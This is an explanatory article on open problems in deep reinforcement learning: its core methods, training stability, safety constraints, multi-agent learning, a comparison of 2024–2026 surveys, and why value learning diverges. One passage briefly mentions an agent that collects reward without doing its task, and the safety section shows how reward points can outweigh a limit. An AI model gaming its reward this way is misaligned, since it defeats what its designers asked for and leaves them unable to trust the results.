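# Open problems in deep reinforcement learning: safety, training stability and multi-agent learning

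## How reinforcement learning with neural networks works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Unlike a system trained to label photographs, it is not given the correct answers. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers to estimate future reward and choose actions. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go and the video game Dota, and engineers have tried them on robots, data centres, share trading and drug dosing. Even so, Klein, Luther and colleagues call current methods "often not yet reliable or mature" in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of one family of training failures.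 The three difficulties that matter most in putting these agents to work are keeping them within safety limits, training them reliably, and having several of them learn in the same environment.

### The loop and the decision problem behind it

We start with one robot in a hypothetical warehouse where a dozen wheeled robots carry shelves of goods to packing stations. Ten times a second, the robot's computer reads a description of the situation, called the state. The state includes the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and whether it is carrying a shelf. The computer picks an action, such as braking or turning left, then receives a reward (say 1 point for a delivered shelf and 0 otherwise) and the next state, and the loop repeats. Each pass through the loop produces a record of the state, action, reward and next state, which researchers call a transition. The methods described below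 all learn from transitions.

The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on earlier history. If the designers knew P and R and the problem were small, they could calculate the best behaviour directly. Usually they know neither, so the agent has to learn from experience.

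The Markov assumption holds only loosely for real robots, because their sensors don't capture everything that matters. A camera cannot see around the end of an aisle, and two aisles may look identical. Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the common fixes, which are to give the agent its last few observations instead of only the latest, or to use a network with a memory.

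What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a delivery worth 1 point counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the robot slightly prefers the shorter route. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.95 and ten decisions a second, that is about two seconds. A penalty for a collision five seconds ahead would then count for only about 8% of its full value, which makes this a poor setting for a heavy machine that needs time to stop. The designer chooses both γ and the reward, and can choose either one badly.

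A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each action (brake 0.7, turn 0.3) instead of a single choice. A value function estimates the expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

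### One update, with numbers

The simplest way to estimate a value is to let the robot finish its task, add up the discounted rewards, and average the totals over many attempts. This works, but it is slow because the totals depend on many chance events and so vary widely, and because the estimate can't be updated until an attempt ends.

Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every single step:

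V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the correction. Suppose the robot's current estimate for its position is V(s) = 0.50. It rolls forward, earns nothing, and arrives at a position whose estimate is V(s′) = 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The bracket, called the temporal-difference error, is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22. With η = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. The estimate rises a little because the robot's prospects looked slightly better after the move than before it.

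Murphy works through a longer example in which the effect of a reward reaches one step further back with each attempt. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells and earns 1 point for stepping off the far end. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. After the first attempt, the estimated value of stepping forward from the last cell is 1, and the other estimates are still zero. On the second attempt, the estimate for the middle cell becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the third, the estimate for the first cell becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

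The middle cell's value came from the estimate for its neighbour, not directly from a reward. This is called bootstrapping: updating a value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate. It greatly reduces the experience needed for learning, but it also spreads errors. If the last cell's value had wrongly been 2, the middle cell's value would have become 1.8. In a table, each estimate is stored separately, so repeated visits correct such errors, and learning provably converges under suitable conditions. In a neural network, correcting one estimate shifts others, possibly including the one inside the target, and the values can then diverge, growing without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a chronological overview, states that the general convergence guarantee no longer holds once deep networks replace the table. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*,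 lists the belief that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks among the practical pitfalls.

### DQN: learning values with a network

A table with one row for every possible camera image would be too large to store, so most practical tasks require neural networks. The deep Q-network, or DQN, made them popular in reinforcement learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced an early version that learned to play Atari games from raw pixels. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the better-known 2015 version played 49 Atari games, using four consecutive frames at a time as input.

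DQN builds on an older rule, Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, so the update's target is the value of acting as well as possible from there on, whatever the agent does next. The agent often does something else because it must explore. Commonly, it takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

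Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data gathered by another. The data can come from older versions of the agent, human demonstrations, or the logs of an existing control system. This would appeal to a warehouse operator with years of records from hand-written software. On-policy methods need fresh data from the current policy, which takes physical robots hours of driving to collect.

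Two techniques make DQN trainable. The first is the replay buffer, which stores a large number of past transitions so that the program can train on random batches of them. Without it, a robot that spends ten minutes in one aisle would train its network on thousands of nearly identical moments in a row. Random sampling breaks up these runs, and storing the transitions lets the program reuse each one many times. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replayed the more important transitions more often and beat uniform sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games.

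The other device is the target network, a frozen copy of the value network that supplies the γ max Q(s′, a′) part of the target. The program updates the copy only occasionally, so this part of the target stays fixed between updates while the value network trains. Murphy calls this a heuristic, which is fair because it slows the feedback between an estimate and its own target without removing it.

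### PPO and SAC: learning the policy itself

DQN is a value-based method that picks the action with the highest estimated value rather than learning a separate policy. This is easy when there are only a few actions, such as five joystick buttons, but awkward for a motor that accepts any torque within a range, because finding the best action becomes a separate search problem.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly, making actions that turned out well more probable and actions that turned out badly less so. They can handle continuous actions, and for many kinds of policy they provably reach a local optimum. However, their estimate of how to adjust the network varies a lot from batch to batch. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by training a value network alongside the policy network. The policy is the actor, and the value function is the critic, whose temporal-difference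 error provides the feedback for training the actor (*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, 2025).

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which is designed to limit how far the policy moves in one round of training. PPO divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and clips this ratio to a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy braked with probability 0.50 in some state. If braking proved better than expected, the training objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.60 but no further. If braking proved worse than expected, the objective rewards lowering it only as far as 0.40. The probability can still move outside this range, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further.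 PPO is on-policy. Textbooks usually class it as a policy gradient method, but it is also an actor-critic method because it trains a value function to estimate advantages.

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is off-policy and uses a replay buffer. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it because existing methods could need millions of steps even on fairly simple tasks and broke down when someone changed a setting. SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step:

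r(s, a) + α × (entropy of the policy in state s)

Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are, and α sets how much weight it gets. If two routes round a pillar are equally good, the agent scores higher by using both, which helps it explore and keeps it from settling on one route too early.

### Three questions about a team of robots

Robots in the warehouse must obey a speed limit near people, keep a minimum distance from obstacles and go to charge when their battery falls below a set level. The return is a sum of points, so points gained elsewhere can outweigh a penalty for breaking a limit. Suppose a delivery adds one point and a near miss subtracts half a point. A risky shortcut that allows one extra delivery but causes one near miss still adds half a point, so a robot that maximizes the return should take it. Researchers therefore often write limits as constraints, separate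 from the reward. Exploration during learning is also a hazard. An agent that explores with ε = 0.1 and decides ten times a second makes about one random choice every second, which is harmless in an Atari game but can be dangerous when a robot is carrying a loaded shelf next to a packer.

Training does not always reach a good policy. Engineers can run the same program twice, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the chance choices during training), and get one robot that delivers and another that circles a pillar. Murphy warns that experiments in the field can vary so much that it is hard to draw valid conclusions. Results vary partly because the agent produces its own training data. When the policy changes, the robot visits different places and sees different things, so the network has to fit examples that keep changing. Klein and colleagues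 see this non-stationarity as the main reason deep reinforcement learning is harder than learning from a fixed set of labelled examples.

When all twelve robots are learning, each one's environment includes the other eleven, so it changes as they learn. Last week aisle four was a good route because the others avoided it, but this week they have all learned to use it and it is jammed. The robot's old experience was accurate when the program recorded it but is now wrong. An MDP doesn't describe this situation from one robot's point of view because its transition probabilities are fixed, so theorists use a more general model called a Markov game.

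### Two meanings of "stable"

Researchers use the word "stability" for two properties, and confusing them leads to bad inferences about safety. Training stability means that performance improves during training without collapsing, and that results are similar across random seeds and settings. Haarnoja and colleagues call SAC "very stable" in this sense because different seeds ended with very similar performance.

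Control engineers used the term "stability" before reinforcement learning researchers did, to describe a machine in operation. The controller (the agent) and the plant (the environment) form a closed loop, each responding to the other. The loop is stable if the system returns to its intended state, or stays near it, after a disturbance. After a bump, a robot with closed-loop stability drifts back to the middle of its lane, while one without it might swing from side to side, wider each time.

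Stable training does not guarantee a stable controller, or vice versa. Ten training runs could all produce the same policy, and that policy could make every robot sway as soon as the shelf is heavier than those in the simulator. Or nine runs could fail and the tenth could produce an excellent controller that recovers from any push. A buyer who reads that an algorithm is "stable" learns something about how reliably it trains, but possibly nothing about how the robot will behave.

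### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers consider unsolved and where they have put their effort. They are weaker evidence of how bad a problem is, because several surveys that agree may all rely on the same few experiments, or even on one much-cited paper.

The SAC paper proves that its underlying procedure converges to the best policy in the permitted class. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, and the paper notes that the exact procedure can run only in the tabular case. The practical algorithm replaces the table with neural networks and cuts each step short, so the proof explains the design but does not guarantee how the algorithm behaves.

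Controlled experiments are the best way to find causes because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed, but their reliability depends heavily on the number of runs. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clip on seven robot tasks with three seeds each, or 21 runs per setting, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip at its usual setting and −0.39 with no clip or other penalty. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to luck, though they note that the average is negative because of a single task on which training went badly wrong. A tighter clip averaged 0.76, and with three seeds per task its difference from 0.82 could easily be chance. All seven tasks were simulated, so the experiment did not test the clip on physical robots.

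Observing a deployed robot shows whether it worked in a real setting with people around, which a simulator cannot show. But deployed robots also rely on emergency stops, older software that takes over when something goes wrong, and engineers on call, in addition to the learned policy. Crediting the learning algorithm with the result therefore requires a comparison, which operators do not always make. Operators also have more reason to publish successes than failures.

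A case report describes one incident in detail, such as an agent that found a way to collect reward without doing its task. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and the details may show how. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, because measuring that also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong.

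## What recent surveys list as unsolved

Survey articles usually end with a list of unsolved problems. Seven surveys from 2024 to 2026 deal with safety limits, reliable training or learning by several agents, but none treats all three in depth. Only a comparison of their lists shows that specialists agree all three remain open, and those specialists chose their papers in very different ways.

### What each survey covers and how its authors chose papers

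*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct treatment of safety limits. It covers both single agents and teams, and concentrates on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises reward while keeping one or more expected costs under a budget. For a warehouse robot, one cost might be the number of times it comes too close to a packer. The current version is dated 30 April 2026. Its introduction and account of earlier work give no search terms or criteria for including or excluding papers.

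Klein and colleagues survey plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to fit new targets as training goes on. They sort about 50 remedies into twelve categories. They cover only single-agent settings, where researchers understand the problem best, and distinguish plasticity loss from related topics. They don't describe a literature search in their statement of scope.

Of these surveys, *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (ACM Computing Surveys, June 2026), by Geng, Pateria and colleagues, gives the fullest account of its literature search. They reviewed about 120 papers published between 2015 and 2024. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "large teams" and "long horizon", followed citations from influential papers and earlier surveys, and favoured leading AI venues. They excluded papers that did not address scaling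 or had no practical use for it. They don't name the databases or say how many papers they rejected, so nobody could repeat the search exactly.

*Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) also reviews learning by several agents, but examines how well the methods cope when conditions change. According to a footnote, it mainly covers work from 2017 onwards in leading venues and favours well-cited and representative papers over a complete list.

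Two surveys focus on practical applications. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, cover systems that interact with people, such as health apps, tutoring software and recommender systems. They describe their work as a narrative review that does not aim to be systematic. Much of the research they discuss concerns bandits, simpler problems in which an action affects the immediate reward but not the next state, so their conclusions apply only partly to deep reinforcement learning. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, focus on robot studies with at least some success outside simulation, mostly from the preceding five years. They grade the maturity of each result and admit that the grades can be subjective, because many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

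*A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of the seven. It covers hand-written rules, game theory, evolutionary algorithms and large language models as well as reinforcement learning. It criticizes earlier surveys for focusing too narrowly on reinforcement learning, neglecting the simulators in which agents train, and omitting the details of building a working system.

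### The problems they name

Kushwaha and colleagues put safety violations during training first among the open problems. Most current methods guarantee safety only on average or in the long run, and allow some violations early in learning. For a warehouse robot, one early violation can be the accident the safety limit was meant to prevent. Ruling out violations requires either very cautious exploration or good prior knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and too much caution can leave the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

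The second problem is ensuring safety when the agent can't see everything that matters, such as when a robot can't see a person around the end of an aisle. If the designers require safety in every situation consistent with what the robot has seen, it may hardly move. They could instead require only a high probability of safety, but then they have to decide what probability is high enough.

Tang and colleagues approach the first of these problems through robotics, asking how a robot can safely collect many useful experiences in the physical world. They note that examples of successful learning on real machines are much rarer than policies trained in simulation and then transferred. Gazi and colleagues describe a different kind of harm, in which a health app experiments too freely with its messages. This can burden users until they delete the app, which also ends the learning.

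Klein and colleagues report that several remedies for plasticity loss reliably improve training results, but that nobody knows why. Researchers can measure symptoms of plasticity loss inside a network and show that they accompany poor performance. They have rarely shown which symptoms cause others, or whether the symptoms cause the poor performance. They also can't measure how non-stationary a learning problem is, so they can't predict which tasks will suffer badly. Engineers have to try remedies one after another, and a remedy that helps on one set of simulated robot tasks can do harm on another.

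Roboticists see reliability slightly differently. Tang and colleagues want algorithms that need much less data than today's on-policy methods and are at least as robust. Off-policy methods could reduce the need for new data by learning from old data, such as the warehouse operator's logs, but they are often less stable, which makes this risky.

The lists grow longest when several agents learn together. Kushwaha and colleagues devote three of their five problems to this case:

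- Decentralised safety. The distance between two drones depends on both of them, and neither may have enough information to keep it above a limit.
- Competing agents. Cars from different manufacturers all need to avoid crashes but don't share a goal, and a car surrounded by reckless drivers may be unable to stay safe without giving up most of its progress.
- Changing environments or populations. A factory adds and removes robots over the years, and a policy that was safe with the old fleet may not be safe with the new one.

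Geng and colleagues name seven difficulties, several of which also affect single agents. Computation grows steeply with team size, agents learning at the same time keep disrupting one another's learning, and training takes a lot of experience. Agents that each see only part of the environment struggle to coordinate. Long tasks are hard to break into manageable pieces. Methods adapt poorly to changing surroundings, and accurate models of how agents affect one another are hard to build. The directions they favour include starting from pretrained policies, learning a model of the environment, and training agents specifically to adapt quickly.

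Hu and colleagues add three problems that an operator would recognise from daily work. Agents may have to act at different times. Their goals may shift between cooperation and competition. They may also have to work with partners they have never trained with, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. In the warehouse, this happens when the operator buys robots from another maker.

The multi-robot list from Tang and colleagues overlaps heavily with these. It includes communication, convergence and stability, scale, non-cooperative settings, and teams of robots with different bodies. The list is based on a section that discusses only seven papers in its three main areas, five of them about avoiding collisions. Tang and colleagues conclude that current work is limited to cooperating robots with the same rewards, actions and observations.

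Gazi and colleagues organise their review around two practical obstacles. The first is that many systems get few chances to interact with the people they serve and have no accurate simulator to train in. The second is that the setting changes enough between deployments to force a redesign. They note that well-known successes usually faced neither obstacle. For example, an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo trained entirely in a detailed simulator, then raced with a fixed policy under rules that did not change. Without these advantages, designers may have to choose between serving current users best and collecting good data for improving the next version.

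The table compares the six surveys that focus on reinforcement learning. "Yes" means the survey presents the problem as open in its own right, and "partly" means the survey raises it while discussing something else.

| Open problem | Kushwaha and colleagues | Klein and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Gazi and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding violations while learning | yes | – | – | – | partly | yes |
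| Acting on incomplete observations | yes | – | yes | partly | – | partly |
| Unstable training or fading ability to learn | partly | yes | yes | partly | – | yes |
| Learning from little experience | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Coping with changed settings, tasks or teams | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Handling many agents | partly | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Handling agents with conflicting aims | yes | – | – | yes | – | yes |
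| Agreeing on measures and benchmarks | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only two of the six surveys fully list safety during learning as an open problem, although it is arguably the most urgent one for anyone running machines near people. This is mostly because the surveys cover different topics. A survey about team size has no particular reason to discuss speed limits, and leaving them out doesn't mean that it treats safety as solved.

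The bottom row has the most support. Five of the six surveys call for better measures, better benchmarks (standard tasks on which researchers compare methods), or both. The lack of common measures also weakens the other rows, because researchers can show that a problem exists but have trouble showing how bad it is or whether this year's methods have reduced it.

Gazi and colleagues, who work mainly on health interventions, and Tang and colleagues, who work mainly on robots, both found that progress is harder where designers can neither simulate people accurately nor gather much experience with them. Their agreement deserves more weight than most because they drew on largely different research. A warehouse operator should therefore expect the parts of the job that involve packers to lag behind driving and navigation.

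### Where they disagree

The sharpest disagreement concerns unstable training. Theorists have long warned against combining bootstrapping, off-policy learning, and function approximation, such as using a network in place of a table. They call the combination the deadly triad because the value estimates can diverge. Klein and colleagues ask, "Is this instability truly inherent, or does it stem from insufficient regularization?" Regularisation techniques restrain a network during training, for example by penalising large weights.

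Two ordinary regularisation techniques together stabilise Baird's counterexample, a small problem constructed to make value learning diverge. Some recent algorithms with suitable normalisation also perform as well or better without a frozen target network like DQN's. If this pattern holds widely, much of what engineers treat as a hazard of reinforcement learning would be a fault in how they train the networks, which standard tools could fix.

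Tang and colleagues give the more traditional explanation, attributing the instability of off-policy methods to the mismatch between the experience in the data and the experience that the new policy would produce. The two accounts could both be right, since the mismatch might start the instability and poor optimisation might let it grow. They differ on whether an engineer can keep the old data and still train safely. Regularisation stabilises one famous example, but the original result still holds because the regularised algorithm is different from the one that diverged. Stabilising that example is also weak evidence about large networks on real tasks. Klein and colleagues accept that their evidence does not show that every problem comes down to optimisation, and they call for tests.

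The surveys also disagree about what holds back teams of agents. Geng and colleagues build their survey around scale, meaning larger teams and longer tasks. Hu and colleagues call for "a shift in focus from scalability alone" towards adaptability, the capacity to keep working when teams, goals or operating conditions change. In the warehouse, a method could scale from 12 robots to 120 but fail to adapt when three of the 12 are replaced with another model of robot, or the reverse.

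The two surveys overlap more than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues include poor adaptation among their seven difficulties and recommend work on teams whose membership changes. They also warn that the number of agents is a poor guide to difficulty, because a few tightly linked agents can be harder to train than many that rarely interact. Hu and colleagues begin their list of open problems with the tension between scale and coordination.

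Neither group directly compares how much performance a team loses when it grows with how much it loses when its members change. In the passage that makes their case, Hu and colleagues cite three papers for the claim that methods often perform worse in changing settings, but give no figure for the loss. Until someone measures both, the right priority depends on the job. A city with thousands of traffic signals needs methods that scale. A warehouse with a dozen robots will probably have problems with adaptability first, since its fleet, layout and stock change every year but its size hardly does.

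The surveys also differ, though less obviously, on who should deal with change. Kushwaha and colleagues want the agent to notice that its policy has become unsafe and correct it quickly. Gazi and colleagues describe people studying the data between deployments and redesigning the system, sometimes altering its sensors, available actions or reward. An agent in a warehouse may be able to adjust to a slippery floor on its own, but it can't decide that it has been rewarded for the wrong thing. Operators will need both approaches and should budget for engineers as well as adaptive software.

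### A problem that falls between the reviews

Unstable training among several learners gets surprisingly little attention, given that it combines two of the three main difficulties. Klein and colleagues examine instability closely but don't cover teams. Geng and colleagues treat teammates' changing behaviour as a central obstacle, but they organise their review around team structure and task length and don't ask whether the networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Tang and colleagues list convergence and stability among the needs of multi-robot research but don't discuss them further.

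The omission matters because a robot learning in a team faces changes in both its own policy and its teammates' policies, and their effects could add up. Klein and colleagues reason that stronger non-stationarity should call for stronger regularisation, but they have no accepted way to measure how strong the non-stationarity is. No survey on this list addresses whether remedies tested on single agents are enough for a team. The question therefore remains open, and an engineer who extends a remedy from one robot to twelve cannot yet know whether it will work.

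### How much weight a survey can bear

A survey without a search protocol is weak evidence that a topic has been little studied. Kushwaha and colleagues write that safe reinforcement learning in changing environments "has seen little study". They may well be right, but a reader can't tell whether they searched thoroughly and found little or only knew of a few papers. A search protocol matters less for claims that a problem exists, because a few sound papers are enough to support them.

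The choice of papers also affects the numbers a survey reports. Hu and colleagues list the traffic simulator SUMO as handling 2 to 6 agents, while Geng and colleagues give a range of 2 to 100. For a football simulator, the first survey lists up to 22 agents and the second lists 11. The figures differ partly because Geng and colleagues recorded settings from the papers they reviewed. A reader who took either range as the simulator's limit could badly misjudge what researchers have tried.

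Multi-agent learning lacks standard benchmarks that are designed for scaling and combine many agents with long tasks, although large tasks and long tasks exist separately. Geng and colleagues report a critical shortage of suitable benchmarks and note that even the popular StarCraft combat tasks involve fewer than 30 agents and at most 400 steps. Hu and colleagues, however, list nine environments that support more than 100 agents. Geng and colleagues themselves include a traffic task with 2,510 signals, each controlled by its own agent, but it lasts only 180 steps. The football simulator runs for up to 3,000 steps but has at most 11 agents. Hu and colleagues also object that many benchmarks offer little room for adjustment, yet their own comparison marks 33 of 45 environments as customisable. The fault may lie more in how researchers use these environments than in what the software allows.

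Choosing papers by their success causes a different distortion. Tang and colleagues focus on work that succeeded outside simulation, which suits their aim of finding out why it succeeded. But readers can't tell from the survey how often similar attempts fail, so it gives a prospective buyer little idea of the chance of success.

Surveys also date quickly, and their contents can be older than the publication year suggests. Geng and colleagues published their survey in June 2026 but included papers only up to 2024, so "open" in their survey means that they found no solution in research up to that year. Their examples of language models directing teams of agents use GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A smaller example is the April 2026 survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, which calls another group's review "forthcoming" although its own reference list dates that review to December 2024.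 Some of the text is evidently older than the survey's date. It is therefore worth looking for newer work on any item in these lists before relying on it.

Several surveys repeat the claim that something grows exponentially with the number of agents, but they differ on what grows. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier survey for the claim that the number of possible joint choices does. For example, if each robot can choose among 5 actions, 12 robots have 5¹², or about 244 million, possible joint choices, and a thirteenth robot multiplies the total by five. Hu and colleagues say the number of dimensions grows exponentially, but it grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Tang and colleagues say the complexity of the interactions grows exponentially, which is a much stronger claim and can't be established by counting joint choices. A robot at one end of a warehouse rarely affects one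 at the other end, and Hu and colleagues observe that interactions in large populations tend to be sparse and local. None of these surveys tests how fast the difficulty of learning grows.

Some of the surveys also share sources. In discussing safe teams, Kushwaha and colleagues take a leading algorithm, its safety guarantee and a set of test tasks from one 2023 paper by Gu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of safe coordination. The surveys by Gazi and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues both cite Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' earlier account of why reinforcement learning is hard to use in practice.

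Researchers' interests and experience affect which problems their surveys list as unsolved. They need a gap to justify writing a survey, and the list of open problems also serves as a research agenda. Kushwaha and colleagues expect solutions to lead to "publishable work at top venues". Geng and colleagues see particular promise in hierarchies, in which some agents direct others, and have published a hierarchical method of their own. Gazi and colleagues illustrate their argument with a health project that members of their team help to run. Such experience is a reason to listen to them, but their lists may omit a mundane fault that stops robots every week if fixing it would not lead to a paper.

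A survey's general verdicts on which methods work need the most careful reading. Klein and colleagues conclude that general regularisation techniques beat remedies designed specifically for plasticity loss, but the strength of their claim varies. They write that the general techniques "often outperform" the specialised ones in the summary, "consistently outperform" them in the introduction and "tend to outperform" them in the conclusion. They also explain that researchers measure plasticity loss in such different ways that nobody can systematically combine the results to find out which method works best under which conditions. Their verdict is therefore an informed reading of studies that are hard to compare. General regularisation is a sensible first thing for an engineer to try, but only a controlled comparison on the engineer's own task can show whether it was the right choice.

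## Theory of training stability: why value learning can diverge

Klein and colleagues asked whether the instability of value learning is inherent or comes from poor regularisation. Part of the answer can come from mathematics, because the basic failure appears even in problems small enough to work through by hand. The theory covers training stability, not closed-loop stability.

### Divergence with a single weight

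A small example shows how the deadly triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning can make value estimates diverge. Suppose a robot rolls from one position to another and receives no rewards, so the true value of both positions is zero. The program has a single weight, w, and estimates the first position's value as w and the second's as 2w. Setting w to zero would make both estimates correct.

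Let w start at 1, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a learning rate η of 0.1. The target for the first position is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, its current estimate is 1, and the error is 0.98. The update therefore raises w to 1.098. But this also raises the second position's estimate to 2.196, so the next target is higher still and the error grows to about 1.08. In general:

w ← w + η(γ × 2w − w) = w[1 + η(2γ − 1)]

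If the program trains only on this transition, every update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value. A smaller learning rate only delays this. At η = 0.001, the same growth takes about 9,500 updates. The estimates diverge whenever γ is above 0.5, and in practice γ is nearly always far higher.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example with the same discount, in which the second state always leads back to itself. Learning moves away from the correct answer even though the model can represent it exactly, so a bigger model is not an obvious cure.

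Removing any one part of the triad stops the growth in this example. With a table, the two estimates are stored separately, so the first converges to 0.99 times the second. Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return of zero, so each update multiplies w by 0.9.

On-policy learning works because it changes the mix of data. If the second position leads back to itself, an update there has a target slightly below the current estimate and multiplies w by 0.996. One such update for each update at the first position is too few to stop the growth, since 1.098 × 0.996 is about 1.094. But a robot that followed this policy would spend most of its time at the second position. With 100 updates there for each one at the first, w shrinks by about a quarter per round. Logs from older software that seldom stopped at the second position would contain few of these updates.

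### Why two parts are usually manageable

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that any two parts can be combined safely. Its example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used bootstrapping and a neural network but learned on-policy, from its own games. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that on-policy temporal-difference learning converges when the estimates are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed features. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves a weaker result for two on-policy algorithms that also improve the policy as they learn. Their weights may oscillate forever but stay within a bounded region.

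However, Gordon's proof covers only linear estimates, and TD-Gammon used a neural network. *Learning to Play* (2026) warns that bootstrapping and function approximation alone can make training diverge, and cites an example from on-policy learning. "Any two are safe" is therefore a sound rule for linear estimates but only a rough guide for deep networks.

Depending on which part they give up, engineers also lose the ability to handle camera images, learn faster or use old logs.

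### Baird's counterexample

In 1995, Baird gave a complete problem in which the learned values diverge even though the program updates every state equally often, so divergence is not limited to programs that train on a single transition.

A common version has six outer states and one inner state, zero reward everywhere, and a discount factor of 0.99. The program estimates the value of a policy that always moves to the inner state. The data come from a different policy, which usually jumps to a random outer state and so visits all seven states equally often. The program uses eight weights to estimate the value of outer state i as 2wᵢ + w₈ and the value of the inner state as w₇ + 2w₈, so all seven estimates share w₈.

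Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and every other weight starts at 1. Each outer estimate is 3 and the inner estimate is 12. Because the policy always leads to the inner state, every state has the same target, 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each outer estimate is 8.88 below the target, and the inner estimate is only 0.12 above it. Over one pass through all seven states, the outer states push w₈ up with a combined strength of 53.28, while the inner state pushes it down with a strength of 0.24. As w₈ rises, the inner estimate rises twice as fast, which raises all the targets.

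The weights diverge for any positive learning rate, even if the program uses the exact transition probabilities and updates all the states at once, so random noise isn't the cause. If the program instead updates states in proportion to how often the evaluated policy visits them, the weights provably converge.

Baird also proposed a fix, the residual-gradient method. Ordinary temporal-difference learning treats the target as a constant when calculating weight updates. The residual-gradient method accounts for the target's dependence on the weights and reduces the squared error directly. In the two-state example, this changes the multiplier from 1.098 to about 0.904. However, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the method can settle on different estimates from those of ordinary learning.

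### What a target network changes

DQN's frozen target network slows the divergence in the two-state example but doesn't prevent it. While the copy stays fixed, w moves towards 1.98 times the copied value. The program then copies the new weight and the process repeats. With a copy every 1,000 updates, w nearly doubles every 1,000 updates instead of every seven or eight.

Target networks can do better on other problems. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that linear Q-learning converges exactly if the interval between copies is long enough and the problem satisfies certain conditions on how errors grow or shrink. Some such condition is necessary because, in the two-state example, each copy magnifies the error 1.98 times and waiting longer between copies doesn't help.

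Divergence in deep networks also seems to be milder than the examples suggest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) tested variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards were limited to between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Estimates often passed a million, but they usually came back down, and they did not grow without limit in any run. The two-state example shows the same pattern when the program has one extra adjustable weight. The estimates rise sharply at first, then fall to zero.

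Their other results only partly fit the theory. Bootstrapping less often reduced the impossible estimates, and sampling that departed further from the natural mix of data increased them. They had expected larger networks to be safer because they are more like a lookup table, but larger networks were less stable. Even when a run recovers, that doesn't undo what a robot did while acting on the inflated estimates.

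### Overestimation

Q-learning can also overestimate values, even when it stores them in a table. Its target uses the highest of several noisy estimates, and the highest estimate tends to be one with positive noise.

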